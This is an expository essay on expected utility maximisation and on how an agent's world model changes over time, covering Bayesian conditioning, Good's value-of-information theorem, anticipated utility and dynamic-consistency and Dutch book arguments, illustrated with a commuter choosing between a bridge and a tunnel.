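# Expected utility maximisation when the agent's world model changes

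## Expected utility and three ways a world model can change

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent assigns probabilities to states of affairs and values to possible outcomes, then picks the option whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. According to Richard Bradley, in *Decision Problems* (2017), the idea goes back to eighteenth-century debates about the value of gambles, and Frank Ramsey was the first to derive it from conditions on preference, in 1926.

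Real agents often change their picture of the world. They hear news, discover that they had misunderstood how something works, and encounter possibilities they had never considered. Whether expected utility theory can still describe an agent after such a change depends on the kind of change and on what one means by "describe".

### States, acts and outcomes

The vocabulary comes from Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. An outcome (Savage's "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act assigns an outcome to each state.

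A commuter drives into town every morning, either over a bridge or through a tunnel. The bridge takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is jammed. The tunnel takes 35 minutes either way. The commuter estimates a 0.3 chance that the bridge is jammed.

| | Bridge clear (0.7) | Bridge jammed (0.3) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bridge | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Take the tunnel | 35 minutes | 35 minutes | 35 minutes |

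In general, the expected utility of an act *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*f*(*s*)),

where the sum runs over the states *s*, P is the agent's probability for each state and u is the utility of the outcome that the act yields there. If the commuter cares only about time, and minds every minute equally, utility is just minus the number of minutes lost. The bridge then scores −32 and the tunnel −35, so the commuter takes the bridge. The choice flips once the chance of a jam passes 0.375.

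The table assumes that the commuter's choice doesn't affect whether the bridge jams, and Savage's theory requires states to be independent of acts in this way. Everything uncertain also goes into the columns. Savage illustrates this with a cook who doesn't know whether a sixth egg is rotten, or whether one rotten egg would ruin a six-egg omelette, and who therefore faces four states instead of two. A commuter who was unsure how long the tunnel takes could split the columns in the same way. The table therefore contains the commuter's whole world model: the states, what each act yields in each state, and how probable each state is.

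### What the two theorems establish

Averaging needs a justification, because there are other ways to choose. A commuter who guarded against the worst case, for example, would take the tunnel every day. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started with preferences among lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have stated probabilities, and asked which preferences fit the averaging rule.

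The statement of their theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
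- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, and Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares them to those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

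Continuity also gives us a way to measure utility. If we assign the 20-minute trip a utility of 1 and the 60-minute trip a utility of 0, the utility of a 35-minute trip is the chance *q* at which the commuter is indifferent between a certain 35 minutes and a gamble that yields 20 minutes with chance *q* and 60 minutes otherwise. For someone who minds every minute equally, *q* = 0.625.

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that violating them costs money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap to something it prefers. A trader can offer it three swaps that return it to the option it started with, but three pence poorer. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that the simple version of this trick fails against an agent who foresees it, but that a rearranged sequence of offers works even then.

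Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes chances as given, but the commuter isn't told that the chance of a jam is 0.3. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He inferred which event a person thinks is more likely from which one they would rather stake a prize on. Suppose someone with a brown egg and a white egg can pick one and win a dollar if it is good. Their choice shows which egg they think is more likely to be good. Similarly, if the commuter is indifferent between betting on a jam and betting on drawing a red ball from an urn where three of the ten balls are red, the commuter's probability for a jam is 0.3.

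For this to work in general, preferences among acts have to meet six axioms. The best known is the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans were going to win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats were, so he concludes that he should buy it without knowing which will win. Formally, if two acts yield the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome doesn't affect how the acts are ranked. Other axioms require that the ranking of outcomes be the same in every state, and that the size of a prize not affect which event the agent would bet on. If an agent's preferences meet all six, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent prefers acts with higher expected utility.

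To get this result, Savage assumed a very demanding set of preferences. The agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that gives an unobstructed bridge crossing exactly when the bridge is jammed.

Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces philosophers' interest in expected utility theory to two separate questions, how one ought to act and what a person's actions reveal about the person's mind. Savage mostly read the theory as advice, and wanted the axioms so that he could check his own decisions for consistency. He allowed that they could also be read as a prediction of how people behave, though a "crude and shallow" one. Neither reading requires anyone to calculate expected utilities. Schwarz stresses that the principle concerns which acts an agent chooses and leaves open how the agent arrives at them, so a commuter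 who takes the bridge out of habit may satisfy it.

The theory can also be read as describing what goes on in an agent's head. Pettigrew contrasts realists, who take probabilities and utilities to be attitudes that produce an agent's preferences, with constructivists, who start from the preferences and treat the two functions as a summary of them. The theorems do not settle which view is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, a person could satisfy all of Savage's axioms and yet have beliefs and desires quite unlike the functions he derived, although the best explanation of such preferences would seem to be that the functions do capture the person's beliefs and desires. The two views differ on what it means for a world model to change. On the realist view, the commuter hears some news, revises a probability, and as a result comes to prefer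 the tunnel, whereas on the constructivist view the preference changes and the new probability records that change.

### Preferences at one moment

Both theorems concern an agent's preferences at a single moment. No axiom in either set connects Monday's preferences with Tuesday's. Savage wrote that his theory "makes no formal reference to time", and he treated a whole plan of successive choices as one act. For example, the commuter might plan tonight to check a traffic camera in the morning and take the tunnel if it shows a jam. If the camera is never wrong, the plan takes 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 35 = 24.5 minutes on average. The commuter therefore ranks the plan tonight as a single act, above both of the simpler ones.

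Savage called this attitude "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with the proverb about crossing bridges when one comes to them. Taken to its limit, it would require people to choose now a single policy covering every detail of the rest of their lives. Savage thought this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do it. He proposed applying the theory to small worlds, which are simplified decision problems of manageable size, but admitted that he could give no general rule for selecting them.

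Treating plans as acts also doesn't establish that the commuter will have the preferences the plan relies on when looking at a jam tomorrow. Tonight's preferences determine only what the commuter now wants to do if the camera shows one.

### Three changes in the model

Suppose the commuter used to take the bridge and now takes the tunnel. Quite different things may have happened.

The commuter may assign new probabilities to the same states. Suppose a traffic announcer warns of delays, so the commuter raises the probability of a jam from 0.3 to 0.5. The bridge now takes 40 minutes on average. The table has the same columns as before, with different probabilities at the top.

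The commuter may instead have replaced one model with another. Suppose the commuter has always assumed that the chance of a jam is 0.3 every morning, regardless of what happened the day before. Then the bridge jams on ten working days in a row. Under this model, such a run has a chance of about six in a million, but the chance of a jam tomorrow is still 0.3 because past mornings carry no information about the next one. The commuter switches to a model in which roadworks go on for weeks and jam the bridge nine mornings out of ten. Each morning can still be either clear or jammed, but the commuter has a new account of how jams come about. Under the old model, no number of jams could have led to the new probability.

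Finally, the states themselves may change. One morning the commuter finds the bridge closed, and the detour takes 90 minutes. The table had no column for this because the commuter had never considered a closure, which is different from judging one improbable or impossible. Decision theorists call the arrival of such a possibility awareness growth. Because an act assigns an outcome to each state, "take the bridge" is now, strictly, a different act, and the commuter's preferences range over a different set of acts.

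A milder change is to split an existing state into finer ones. Savage obtained small worlds from larger ones by ignoring distinctions between states, so each state of the small world stands for a set of states of the large one. A commuter who splits "jammed" into "jammed by an accident" and "jammed by roadworks" is restoring a distinction. The closed bridge is a different kind of change, because neither of the old states included it.

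Omissions like this are to be expected. Bradley observes that anyone who tried to list every feature of the world would run out of time before deciding anything, and that a useful table keeps the features to which the choice is sensitive. But the commuter has to use the current model to judge which features those are. The three changes can also happen together, as when someone adopts the roadworks story and splits the jammed state at the same time.

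The agent's model and the world can change independently. If roadworks begin while the commuter is on holiday, the real frequency of jams may double while the commuter's model stays the same. A false rumour can change the model even though the traffic is the same. An agent also does not need a new model every time the world changes, because a state can be an entire history. In one of Savage's examples, a person is uncertain about the noon temperature in Chicago on every day for four thousand years, and a single state includes all the rises and falls over that period.

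A change in what the agent wants is different from a change in its world model. Suppose the chance of a jam is still 0.3, but the commuter has come to hate long waits, so that every minute beyond the fortieth counts double. A jam now counts as 80 minutes, the bridge averages 38, and the commuter takes the tunnel. Someone watching only the car would see the same switch as after the traffic warning. Pettigrew's book is about changes of this sort. His character Aneri is choosing between police training and a job in conservation, and she expects that police work would make her value conformity more than she does now. She has to decide which values to choose by, and knowing everything about both careers would not settle that. Wants and world model are harder to separate when an agent has stated a goal in concepts that a new model drops.

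### Representation at a time and over time

An agent has a *representation at a time* if its choices at each moment maximise expected utility for some probabilities and utilities held at that moment. A *representation over time* is stronger, because it requires one prior (the agent's starting probabilities) and one utility function that together account for the choices at every moment. The agent must also revise its probabilities by conditioning, which means that the new probability of anything is its old probability given the evidence.

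In each of the stories above, the commuter maximises expected utility every morning, assigning a probability to each state and taking the route with the smaller expected loss. But this is a weak requirement, because a commuter who put the chance of a jam at 0.3 on Monday, 0.9 on Tuesday and 0.1 on Wednesday, for no reason, would also meet it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the story of Ulysses to distinguish rationality at a time from rationality over time. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but he foresees that their song will change his preferences, so he has himself tied to the mast. Given what he expects, that is his best option when he chooses. Some philosophers hold that he still falls short of rationality over the voyage as a whole, because he would have done better to sail past unbound if his later self had kept to the plan.

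The commuter's stories differ when we compare choices made at different times. The traffic warning is easy to handle. If the announcer issues warnings on 70 per cent of jammed mornings and 30 per cent of clear ones, conditioning on a warning raises the probability of a jam from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, and a single prior accounts for choosing both the bridge yesterday and the tunnel today.

The ten jams are harder to account for, because conditioning with the urn model as the prior leaves the chance of a jam at 0.3, so the commuter should return to the bridge on the eleventh day. A theorist could keep the representation by attributing to the commuter a richer prior that gave the roadworks story a little probability from the start. One in a thousand would be enough, since the chance of an eleventh jam after ten would then be about 0.89. A constructivist may accept this prior if it fits the commuter's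 choices, but a realist will want to know whether the commuter ever considered roadworks.

The original prior doesn't help with the closed bridge. It covered two states and assigned the closure no probability, not even zero, so conditioning had no probability to raise. To keep a single prior, the theorist would have to define it on a larger set of states than the commuter had, and that prior could not represent the commuter's initial beliefs.

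## Learning as conditioning on one fixed prior

An agent's beliefs can change every day while its prior stays the same. This requires a prior that assigns probabilities to combinations of a state of the world and the evidence the agent might receive about it. The agent's belief each day is then the prior conditioned on the evidence so far.

Suppose the commuter can listen to a radio traffic report before leaving. The station broadcasts a warning with probability 0.8 if there is a jam and 0.2 if there isn't. The commuter still puts the chance of a jam at 0.3, and multiplies the probabilities of traffic conditions by these conditional probabilities to get the probability of each combination of traffic and report.

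| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge jammed | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bridge clear | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1 |

Once the commuter hears a warning, only the "Warning" column matters. Jams account for 0.24 of its total of 0.38, so the chance of a jam is now 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If there is no warning, the chance falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

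P(*s* | *e*) = P(*e* | *s*) P(*s*) / P(*e*),

where *s* is a state, *e* is the evidence and P(*e*) is the probability of that evidence summed over all states. No number in the table changes when the commuter turns on the radio. The commuter just discards the column that turned out to be false and rescales the other so that it sums to 1.

Odds make repeated updating easier to follow. The odds of a jam start at 3 to 7. A warning is four times as likely in a jam as on a clear morning, so it raises the odds to 12 to 7, which is again a probability of 0.63. If a second, equally reliable station that makes its mistakes independently also broadcasts a warning, the odds rise to 48 to 7, or a probability of 0.87. If it is silent instead, the odds return to 3 to 7. The order of the reports makes no difference.

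### Planning beforehand and updating afterwards

Before turning on the radio, the commuter could write down a complete plan, with a route for each report. There are four such plans.

| Route after a warning | Route after no warning | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Bridge | 32 minutes |
| Tunnel | Tunnel | 35 minutes |
| Tunnel | Bridge | 28.1 minutes |
| Bridge | Tunnel | 38.9 minutes |

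The best plan is to take the tunnel after a warning and the bridge otherwise. The commuter would make the same choices by waiting for the report before deciding. After a warning, the bridge takes 45 minutes on average and the tunnel 35, so the commuter takes the tunnel. Without a warning, the bridge takes about 24 minutes on average, which is faster than the tunnel, so the commuter takes the bridge.

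This is no coincidence. The expected utility of any plan can be written as

EU(plan) = Σₑ P(*e*) [ Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) u(*f*ₑ(*s*)) ],

where *f*ₑ is the act the agent plans to choose after evidence *e*. The route for a warning appears only in the bracket for warnings, so changing it has no effect on the other bracket. To make the whole sum as large as possible, the agent has to make each bracket as large as possible, and each bracket is exactly the expected utility that the agent will calculate after conditioning on that evidence. An agent that conditions will therefore carry out the best plan without ever having drawn it up. This takes much of the sting out of Savage's worry that nobody could choose a policy for a whole lifetime in advance.

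The argument assumes that the agent wants the same things before and after the evidence, and that its options after each report don't depend on what it planned to do after the others. It also doesn't settle what the agent should do after *e* if P(*e*) is zero. The bracket for *e* then has no weight, so every choice there is equally good beforehand, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

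The same equivalence holds over many periods. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation in the Days of Samuelson* (Cogley, Colacito and Sargent, 2005), a central bank chooses an inflation rate every quarter without knowing which of two models of the economy is true. Its best rule bases the choice on the current state of the economy and the probability it currently gives to one of the models, which it revises by Bayes' rule. Cogley and colleagues repeatedly substitute the revision formula into this rule, which eliminates the intermediate probabilities. Each quarter's choice then depends only on the data so far and the original prior, so a central bank that appears to change its mind every quarter may be following a single strategy throughout.

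### Free evidence

Listening to the radio cuts the commuter's average loss from 32 minutes to 28.1. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can never raise an agent's average loss, provided the agent conditions on the evidence and maximises expected utility. Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025).

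The commuter is free to ignore the report. "Take the bridge whatever the report" is one of the four plans, and it averages 32 minutes, so the best of the four can't average more than that. In symbols,

Σₑ P(*e*) maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(*e*) EU(*a* | *e*) = maxₐ EU(*a*).

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each piece of evidence, while on the right it has to pick one act for all of them.

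Evidence can also be worth nothing. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) proves that this happens exactly when an act that is best now would still be best after any evidence the agent might get. Suppose a worse station broadcasts warnings on 55 per cent of jammed mornings and 45 per cent of clear ones. A warning would raise the chance of a jam to 0.34, below the 0.375 at which the commuter changes route. The commuter takes the same route with or without a warning, so the average loss is still 32 minutes.

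The guarantee fails if the agent is not free to ignore the report. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes this point for agents who judge their options by the worst case over a range of probabilities, but it also applies to the ordinary commuter. If an employer requires staff to use the tunnel after any warning, the bad station raises the average loss to 32.6 minutes, and the commuter would be better off without the radio.

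Several other conditions matter. Getting the evidence must take little or no time or other resources. The good station, for example, is worth listening to only if that takes the commuter less than 3.9 minutes. Schwarz points out in the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem also presupposes that having the evidence does not itself change how good the outcomes are. If a commuter finds a jam more miserable after being warned about it, the calculation above is incomplete.

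London and Mohseni list three further requirements and name the people who showed that the theorem fails without them. First, states have to be independent of acts, and in dealings with other people they often aren't. Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that other people's responses to someone acquiring information can reduce welfare. An employer might excuse lateness only in drivers who couldn't have foreseen the jam, which gives the commuter a reason to leave the radio off. Second, the agent has to be dynamically consistent, meaning that it will later carry out the plan it now thinks best. A commuter who expects to panic at any warning and go home should probably not listen to one. Third, the prior has to meet technical restrictions that matter when there are infinitely many states.

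Good's theorem is also hard to apply to experiments that someone has to perform. Alexander Pruss tries to extend it by comparing an agent who performs an experiment and learns the result with one who performs it without learning the result. The theorem applies to that pair, and if the experiment has no other effects, performing it without learning the result is as good as not performing it. But as Pruss (2026) admits, some experiments can't be performed without learning the result, so this comparison may not be possible.

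Suppose the commuter will say only that the chance of a jam is between 0.2 and 0.5. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem doesn't hold for agents with such imprecise beliefs, under the plausible theories of how they should choose. Part of the dispute is about how an agent should handle a sequence of decisions, and Bradley and Steele defend a particular answer.

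Dropping the requirement that evidence be certain causes fewer problems. If the radio crackles and the commuter is only 70 per cent sure that the announcer gave a warning, Richard Jeffrey's rule takes a weighted average of the two possible posteriors, which gives 0.7 × 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.47. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to agents who update this way.

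### What a Bayesian expects to believe later

Before listening, the commuter can work out that their probability of a jam has a 0.38 chance of rising to 0.63 and a 0.62 chance of falling to 0.10. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3, which is the commuter's current probability.

The derivation takes one line. For any proposition *A*,

Σₑ P(*e*) P(*A* | *e*) = Σₑ P(*A* and *e*) = P(*A*).

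This is the martingale property. A Bayesian may be sure that the evidence will change its beliefs, but can't expect them to move in a particular direction on average. If the commuter expected to be more worried about the bridge after reading the report, they should already be more worried. Psychologists and economists have used this property to design statistical tests of people's forecasts.

The average uses the agent's own probabilities. Someone who knows more, such as an engineer standing on the bridge, can predict which way the commuter's opinion will tend to move. If the bridge is jammed, the commuter's probability of a jam will average 0.52 after the report, and if it is clear, 0.20.

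The commuter can, however, expect to become more accurate. Before the report, the commuter gives the truth a probability of 0.3 if there is a jam and 0.7 if there isn't, which averages 0.58. After the report, the average is 0.71. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *the principle of predicted improvement*, one commenter derives this kind of improvement from Good's theorem by imagining an agent rewarded for accurate probabilities.

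The agent also doesn't expect its revisions to wear off. If bad news lowers an investor's estimate of long-run economic growth by half a percentage point, their forecast of next year's estimate falls by the same amount. In *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium*, Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer (2013) use this to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets. In one of their models, the economy falls into a four-year depression about once a century, and investors don't know exactly how often depressions start or how long they last. After seeing a century of data, the investors demand an extra return of 5.7 per cent a year on shares, compared with 1.1 per cent if they knew the true probabilities. The extra return on American shares from 1929 to 2011 was 5.1 per cent a year.

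That result depends on investors wanting uncertainty resolved early, even if the news won't change anything they do. Standard expected utility theory excludes this preference. In a simpler version of the model, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues find that learning has no effect on the extra return if investors have logarithmic utility and are indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved. So their figures are good evidence that permanent changes of belief can matter a great deal, but not that they matter this much to an expected utility maximiser.

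### A world that changes while the agent learns

In the examples so far, the evidence is about something that doesn't change. But roadworks start and finish, and economies go in and out of recession. One prior can cover these changes too if it includes hidden states, which are features of the world that the agent can't observe directly and that may change from day to day.

Suppose that each night roadworks start with probability 0.01 if none are under way, and finish with probability 0.05 if some are. The bridge jams on 90 per cent of mornings during roadworks and on 30 per cent of other mornings. The commuter never sees the roadworks, but finds out each evening whether the bridge jammed, whichever route they took.

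If the commuter starts certain that there were no roadworks yesterday, the chance of a jam this morning is 0.306. The chance for the next morning is 0.32 after one jam and 0.365 after two, and the commuter still takes the bridge. After three jams in a row it reaches 0.46, and the commuter switches to the tunnel. A clear morning after that lowers it to 0.33, and the commuter returns to the bridge.

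The commuter has one fixed prior, which assigns a probability to every possible history of roadworks and jams. Each evening's news eliminates some histories. The chance of roadworks also changes overnight without any news, because some roadworks finish and others start. This is consistent with the martingale property, which applies to a single dated proposition, such as "there will be roadworks on 1 June", whereas "there are roadworks today" is a different proposition every morning.

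The commuter might not know how often roadworks start and finish. That can go into the prior as well. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics*, study a household whose income and investment returns depend on the condition of the economy. The economy moves at random from one condition to another, and the household has a list of candidate tables of the probabilities of each move, P₁ to P_N, with a probability θᵢ for each candidate. When the economy moves from condition *z* to condition *z′*, the household revises these by Bayes' rule:

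new θᵢ = θᵢ Pᵢ(*z*, *z′*) / Σⱼ θⱼ Pⱼ(*z*, *z′*).

The household's best level of spending then depends on its wealth, the condition of the economy and the whole list of θs. Ma and Zhang prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a unique best rule exists. In their simulations, households that initially give some probability to the economy being less stable than it is save more as a precaution. The precaution fades as they learn the truth, but the extra wealth remains and helps them keep their spending steady in later years.

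An agent can seemingly handle any amount of change this way if it thought of the change beforehand. The household can learn which table is right because the right one was on its list.

### Updating without planning to update

An agent that applies Bayes' rule perfectly can still fail to follow the best plan if it makes each decision as though it would never revise its probabilities again. David Kreps defended a model of this behaviour, known as anticipated utility, in a 1997 lecture, *Anticipated Utility and Dynamic Choice* (1998).

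An anticipated-utility agent plans for the long term but ignores the prospect of learning. A commuter who reasons this way would buy a season ticket if it paid for itself over a year. In the evening, however, the commuter would place no value on hearing the next morning's traffic report, even though they would take the tunnel if they happened to hear a warning on the radio.

Suppose a ferry opens. It takes the same time every day, either 15 minutes or 51, and the commuter thinks the two are equally likely. There is no traffic report, so the bridge averages 32 minutes. The only way to find out how long the ferry takes is to try it.

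The anticipated-utility commuter compares an average of 33 minutes for the ferry with 32 for the bridge, and takes the bridge. The commuter learns nothing about the ferry that day, so the comparison is the same every morning after, and the commuter never tries the ferry.

A commuter who plans for two days sees that the first crossing will settle the matter. If the ferry takes 15 minutes, the commuter will use it again, and if it takes 51, the commuter will go back to the bridge. The expected total is

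33 + (½ × 15 + ½ × 32) = 56.5 minutes,

compared with 64 for taking the bridge twice. Trying the ferry costs one extra minute on the first day and saves 8.5 minutes on average on every later day.

Both commuters have the same prior, care about the same minutes and would update in the same way. The anticipated-utility commuter has a representation at a time, since each morning's choice is the best for that day given that morning's probabilities. But taking the bridge twice is not the best two-day plan under the prior. A theorist would have to attribute something else to this commuter, such as a complete lack of concern for tomorrow, to find a representation over time. Planning and updating are still equivalent, but only if the expected utility the agent calculates each morning includes the value of what it might learn.

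Economists use anticipated utility mainly because the full problem is hard to solve. A planner who expects to learn must work out the best choice for every belief it might come to hold, and the number of possible beliefs grows very quickly with the number of unknown quantities. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Agent-level Adaptive Learning*, describe models of the whole economy in which people hold simple, linear views of how things change and choose optimally as if those views were correct. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) examines when a problem with learning can be replaced by one with a fixed belief.

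An anticipated-utility agent loses less if it would get the evidence anyway. The ferry is close to the worst case, since an agent that doesn't board learns nothing. The central bank studied by Cogley and colleagues is in a much better position. In one of its two models, associated with Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, higher inflation lowers unemployment. In the other, associated with Robert Lucas, inflation that people expect has no effect on unemployment. A bank that plans to learn will vary inflation partly to find out which model is true, whereas an anticipated-utility bank never varies it for that reason.

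The difference was small. Starting from even odds and with unemployment at its natural rate, the bank that experimented took a median of 39 quarters to become almost certain of the truth when the Samuelson–Solow model was true, and the bank that didn't took 45. When the Lucas model was true, the figures were 87 and 93. Much of the evidence came from random shocks to the economy. Ordinary policy added to it, because a bank that believes in the trade-off moves inflation up and down when exploiting it. But when the Lucas model was true, average inflation over ten years was in some cases about 40 per cent higher under the bank that didn't experiment. Cogley and colleagues point out that the setting also made learning easy, since the bank knew both models exactly and only had to decide between them.

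When a household decides how much to save, its spending usually has no effect on what it learns about its future income, so it has nothing to gain from experimenting. But an anticipated-utility household can still misjudge risk. Suppose bad years come with a probability of either 0.1 or 0.5, and the household thinks the two are equally likely, so the chance of a bad year next year is 0.3. If the household treats that figure as final, it puts the chance of five bad years in a row at 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. Its own prior implies a chance of about 1.6 per cent, because each bad year would be evidence for the higher probability.

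*Anticipated Utility and Rational Expectations as Approximations of Bayesian Decision Making* (Cogley and Sargent, 2008) examines how much such errors matter. It calculates the exact Bayesian rule for several problems in which a consumer tries to keep spending steady without knowing the probabilities that govern the economy. It then compares that rule with two shortcuts, anticipated utility and rational expectations. Rational expectations is the usual assumption in economics that the consumer already knows the true probabilities. Anticipated utility came closer to the Bayesian rule.

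In their earlier working paper, Cogley and Sargent (2005) report that both the Bayesian and the anticipated-utility consumer demand more compensation for bearing risk than a consumer who knows the probabilities. An economist who assumes that people have finished learning will therefore underestimate the price of risk in financial markets, and will do better to assume that people are still learning but ignore this when they make decisions.

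## Arguments that belief revision must be Bayesian

Conditioning lets an agent carry out its best plan without drawing it up, but some other way of revising beliefs might do just as well. Several arguments are meant to show that no other way does. If they work, an agent that has an expected utility representation at a time must also have one over time, or else lose something by its own standards.

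Suppose the commuter underreacts to the radio. In the evening they plan to take the tunnel after a warning and the bridge otherwise, which averages 28.1 minutes. In the morning there is a warning, but they raise the chance of a jam from 0.3 to only 0.35, instead of 0.63. They now expect the bridge to take 20 + 0.35 × 40 = 34 minutes, against 35 for the tunnel, so they take the bridge. Since they also take the bridge when there is no warning, their average is 32 minutes, and they lose the 3.9 minutes that the radio could have saved them.

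The commuter's plan in the evening and choice in the morning each maximise expected utility given the probabilities the commuter holds at the time. If there is a mistake, it is in how the morning's probabilities relate to the evening's.

### Dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency means carrying out the plan one judged best. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, states it as a condition on two acts *f* and *g* that yield the same outcomes whenever an event E does not occur. The agent must rank *f* at least as high as *g* before learning E if and only if it does so afterwards.

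For an agent that maximises expected utility at both times, with the same utilities, this condition forces Bayes' rule. Let P be its probabilities before it learns E, and Q its probabilities afterwards. Since *f* and *g* differ only within E, the agent prefers *f* beforehand when

Σ P(*s*) [u(*f*(*s*)) − u(*g*(*s*))] > 0,

summing over the states in E. Afterwards it prefers *f* when the same sum with Q in place of P is positive. The two sums must agree in sign for every possible pair of acts, which can happen only if Q(*s*) is the same multiple of P(*s*) for every state in E. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so that multiple is 1/P(E), and Q(*s*) = P(*s*)/P(E).

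The argument depends on considering every pair of acts. A commuter who raised the probability of a jam to 0.5 after a warning would still take the tunnel and would lose nothing. But if the tunnel took 42 minutes, the same commuter would expect the bridge to take 40 and choose it, although the evening's probabilities give the bridge an expected time of 45 minutes after a warning. Any wrong probability would lead the agent to pick the worse act in some choice, but an agent that never faces such a choice loses nothing by its error.

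*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) proves a result without assuming expected utility at the start. As *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) summarises it, an agent that is dynamically consistent and satisfies all of Savage's axioms other than the sure-thing principle must revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Apart from the familiar demands on how the agent ranks acts, outcomes and bets, these axioms require only that it prefer at least one outcome to another, and that it can divide the states so finely that changing an act on any one piece never reverses a strict preference.

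These axioms all concern a single moment, so the argument needs dynamic consistency to connect the agent's earlier and later beliefs. Someone who accepts the axioms but rejects Bayes' rule has to explain why an agent may drop its earlier plans.

### Hammond's decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond reached a similar conclusion from a different premise in his 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. His argument uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams of everything that may happen. At some branch points the agent acts, at others a lottery with known chances takes place, and at others the agent learns something about the state of the world. Each path ends in a consequence.

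Hammond assumes that the agent's behaviour is defined for every finite decision tree. At each branch point, the agent behaves as it would have if it had started there. His crucial premise is that the consequences it ends up with depend only on which consequences were available, not on the shape of the tree.

Suppose a decision tree starts with a lottery that lets the agent choose between A and B with probability *q* and gives it C otherwise. If the agent prefers A to B, it will choose A when it can, so it ends up with a mixture of A and C. Another tree offers a direct choice between that mixture and the corresponding mixture of B and C. The same consequences are available, so the agent has to choose the mixture with A there too. This requirement is the independence axiom. If an uncertain event replaces the lottery, the same reasoning gives the sure-thing principle.

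Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, refines the argument and proves that behaviour can meet these conditions if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and obey both principles. If the preferences are also continuous and rank outcomes the same way in every state, the agent maximises expected utility, with conditional probabilities that follow Bayes' rule. He has to exclude events with zero probability, because otherwise the agent could do anything at a branch point it was certain never to reach, and the premises would lead to complete indifference.

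The underreacting commuter violates the premise about shape. If they had to commit to one of the four plans in the evening, they would pick one that takes the tunnel after a warning. But if they wait to choose until they hear the report, they take the bridge every day, even though the same four plans are available.

Hammond says that plans are typically inconsistent over time, but he considers this irrelevant because only the move an agent actually makes at each point counts. He therefore doesn't require agents to keep to their plans. He argues that an agent should ignore the shape of the decision tree because one that doesn't will end up with consequences it could have foreseen regretting. He takes an example from Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to pay $2,228.41 for one with a radio. If the man already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. The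 two choices describe the same purchase differently, and on reflection the man thinks one of his answers is wrong.

The argument is persuasive when the consequences are the same. Schwarz, in the blog post *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, points out that an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and some agents care about how they got there. For someone who values keeping their word, taking the tunnel after promising to take it is a different outcome from taking it without having promised. The same outcome then can't occur at two places in the tree, so the trees can't be compared as the argument requires. Schwarz suggests running the argument only for agents who care about nothing but money, and then asking which general rule best fits the result. This repair is reasonable, but it makes the argument an inference to the best explanation instead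 of a proof.

### The Dutch book for conditioning

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Teller (1973) published a Dutch book argument for conditioning in *Conditionalization and observation* and credited it entirely to David Lewis.

Suppose a bookie knows that the commuter will move to 0.35 after a warning, and otherwise knows only what the commuter knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe for the bets. With a stake of $100, the bookie sells the commuter three tickets in the evening. If there is a warning in the morning, the bookie buys a fourth from the commuter for $35.

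| | Commuter pays | No warning | Warning, clear | Warning, jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if there is a warning and a jam | $24.00 | 0 | 0 | +$100 |
| $63.16 if there is no warning | $39.16 | +$63.16 | 0 | 0 |
| $28.16 if there is a warning | $10.70 | 0 | +$28.16 | +$28.16 |
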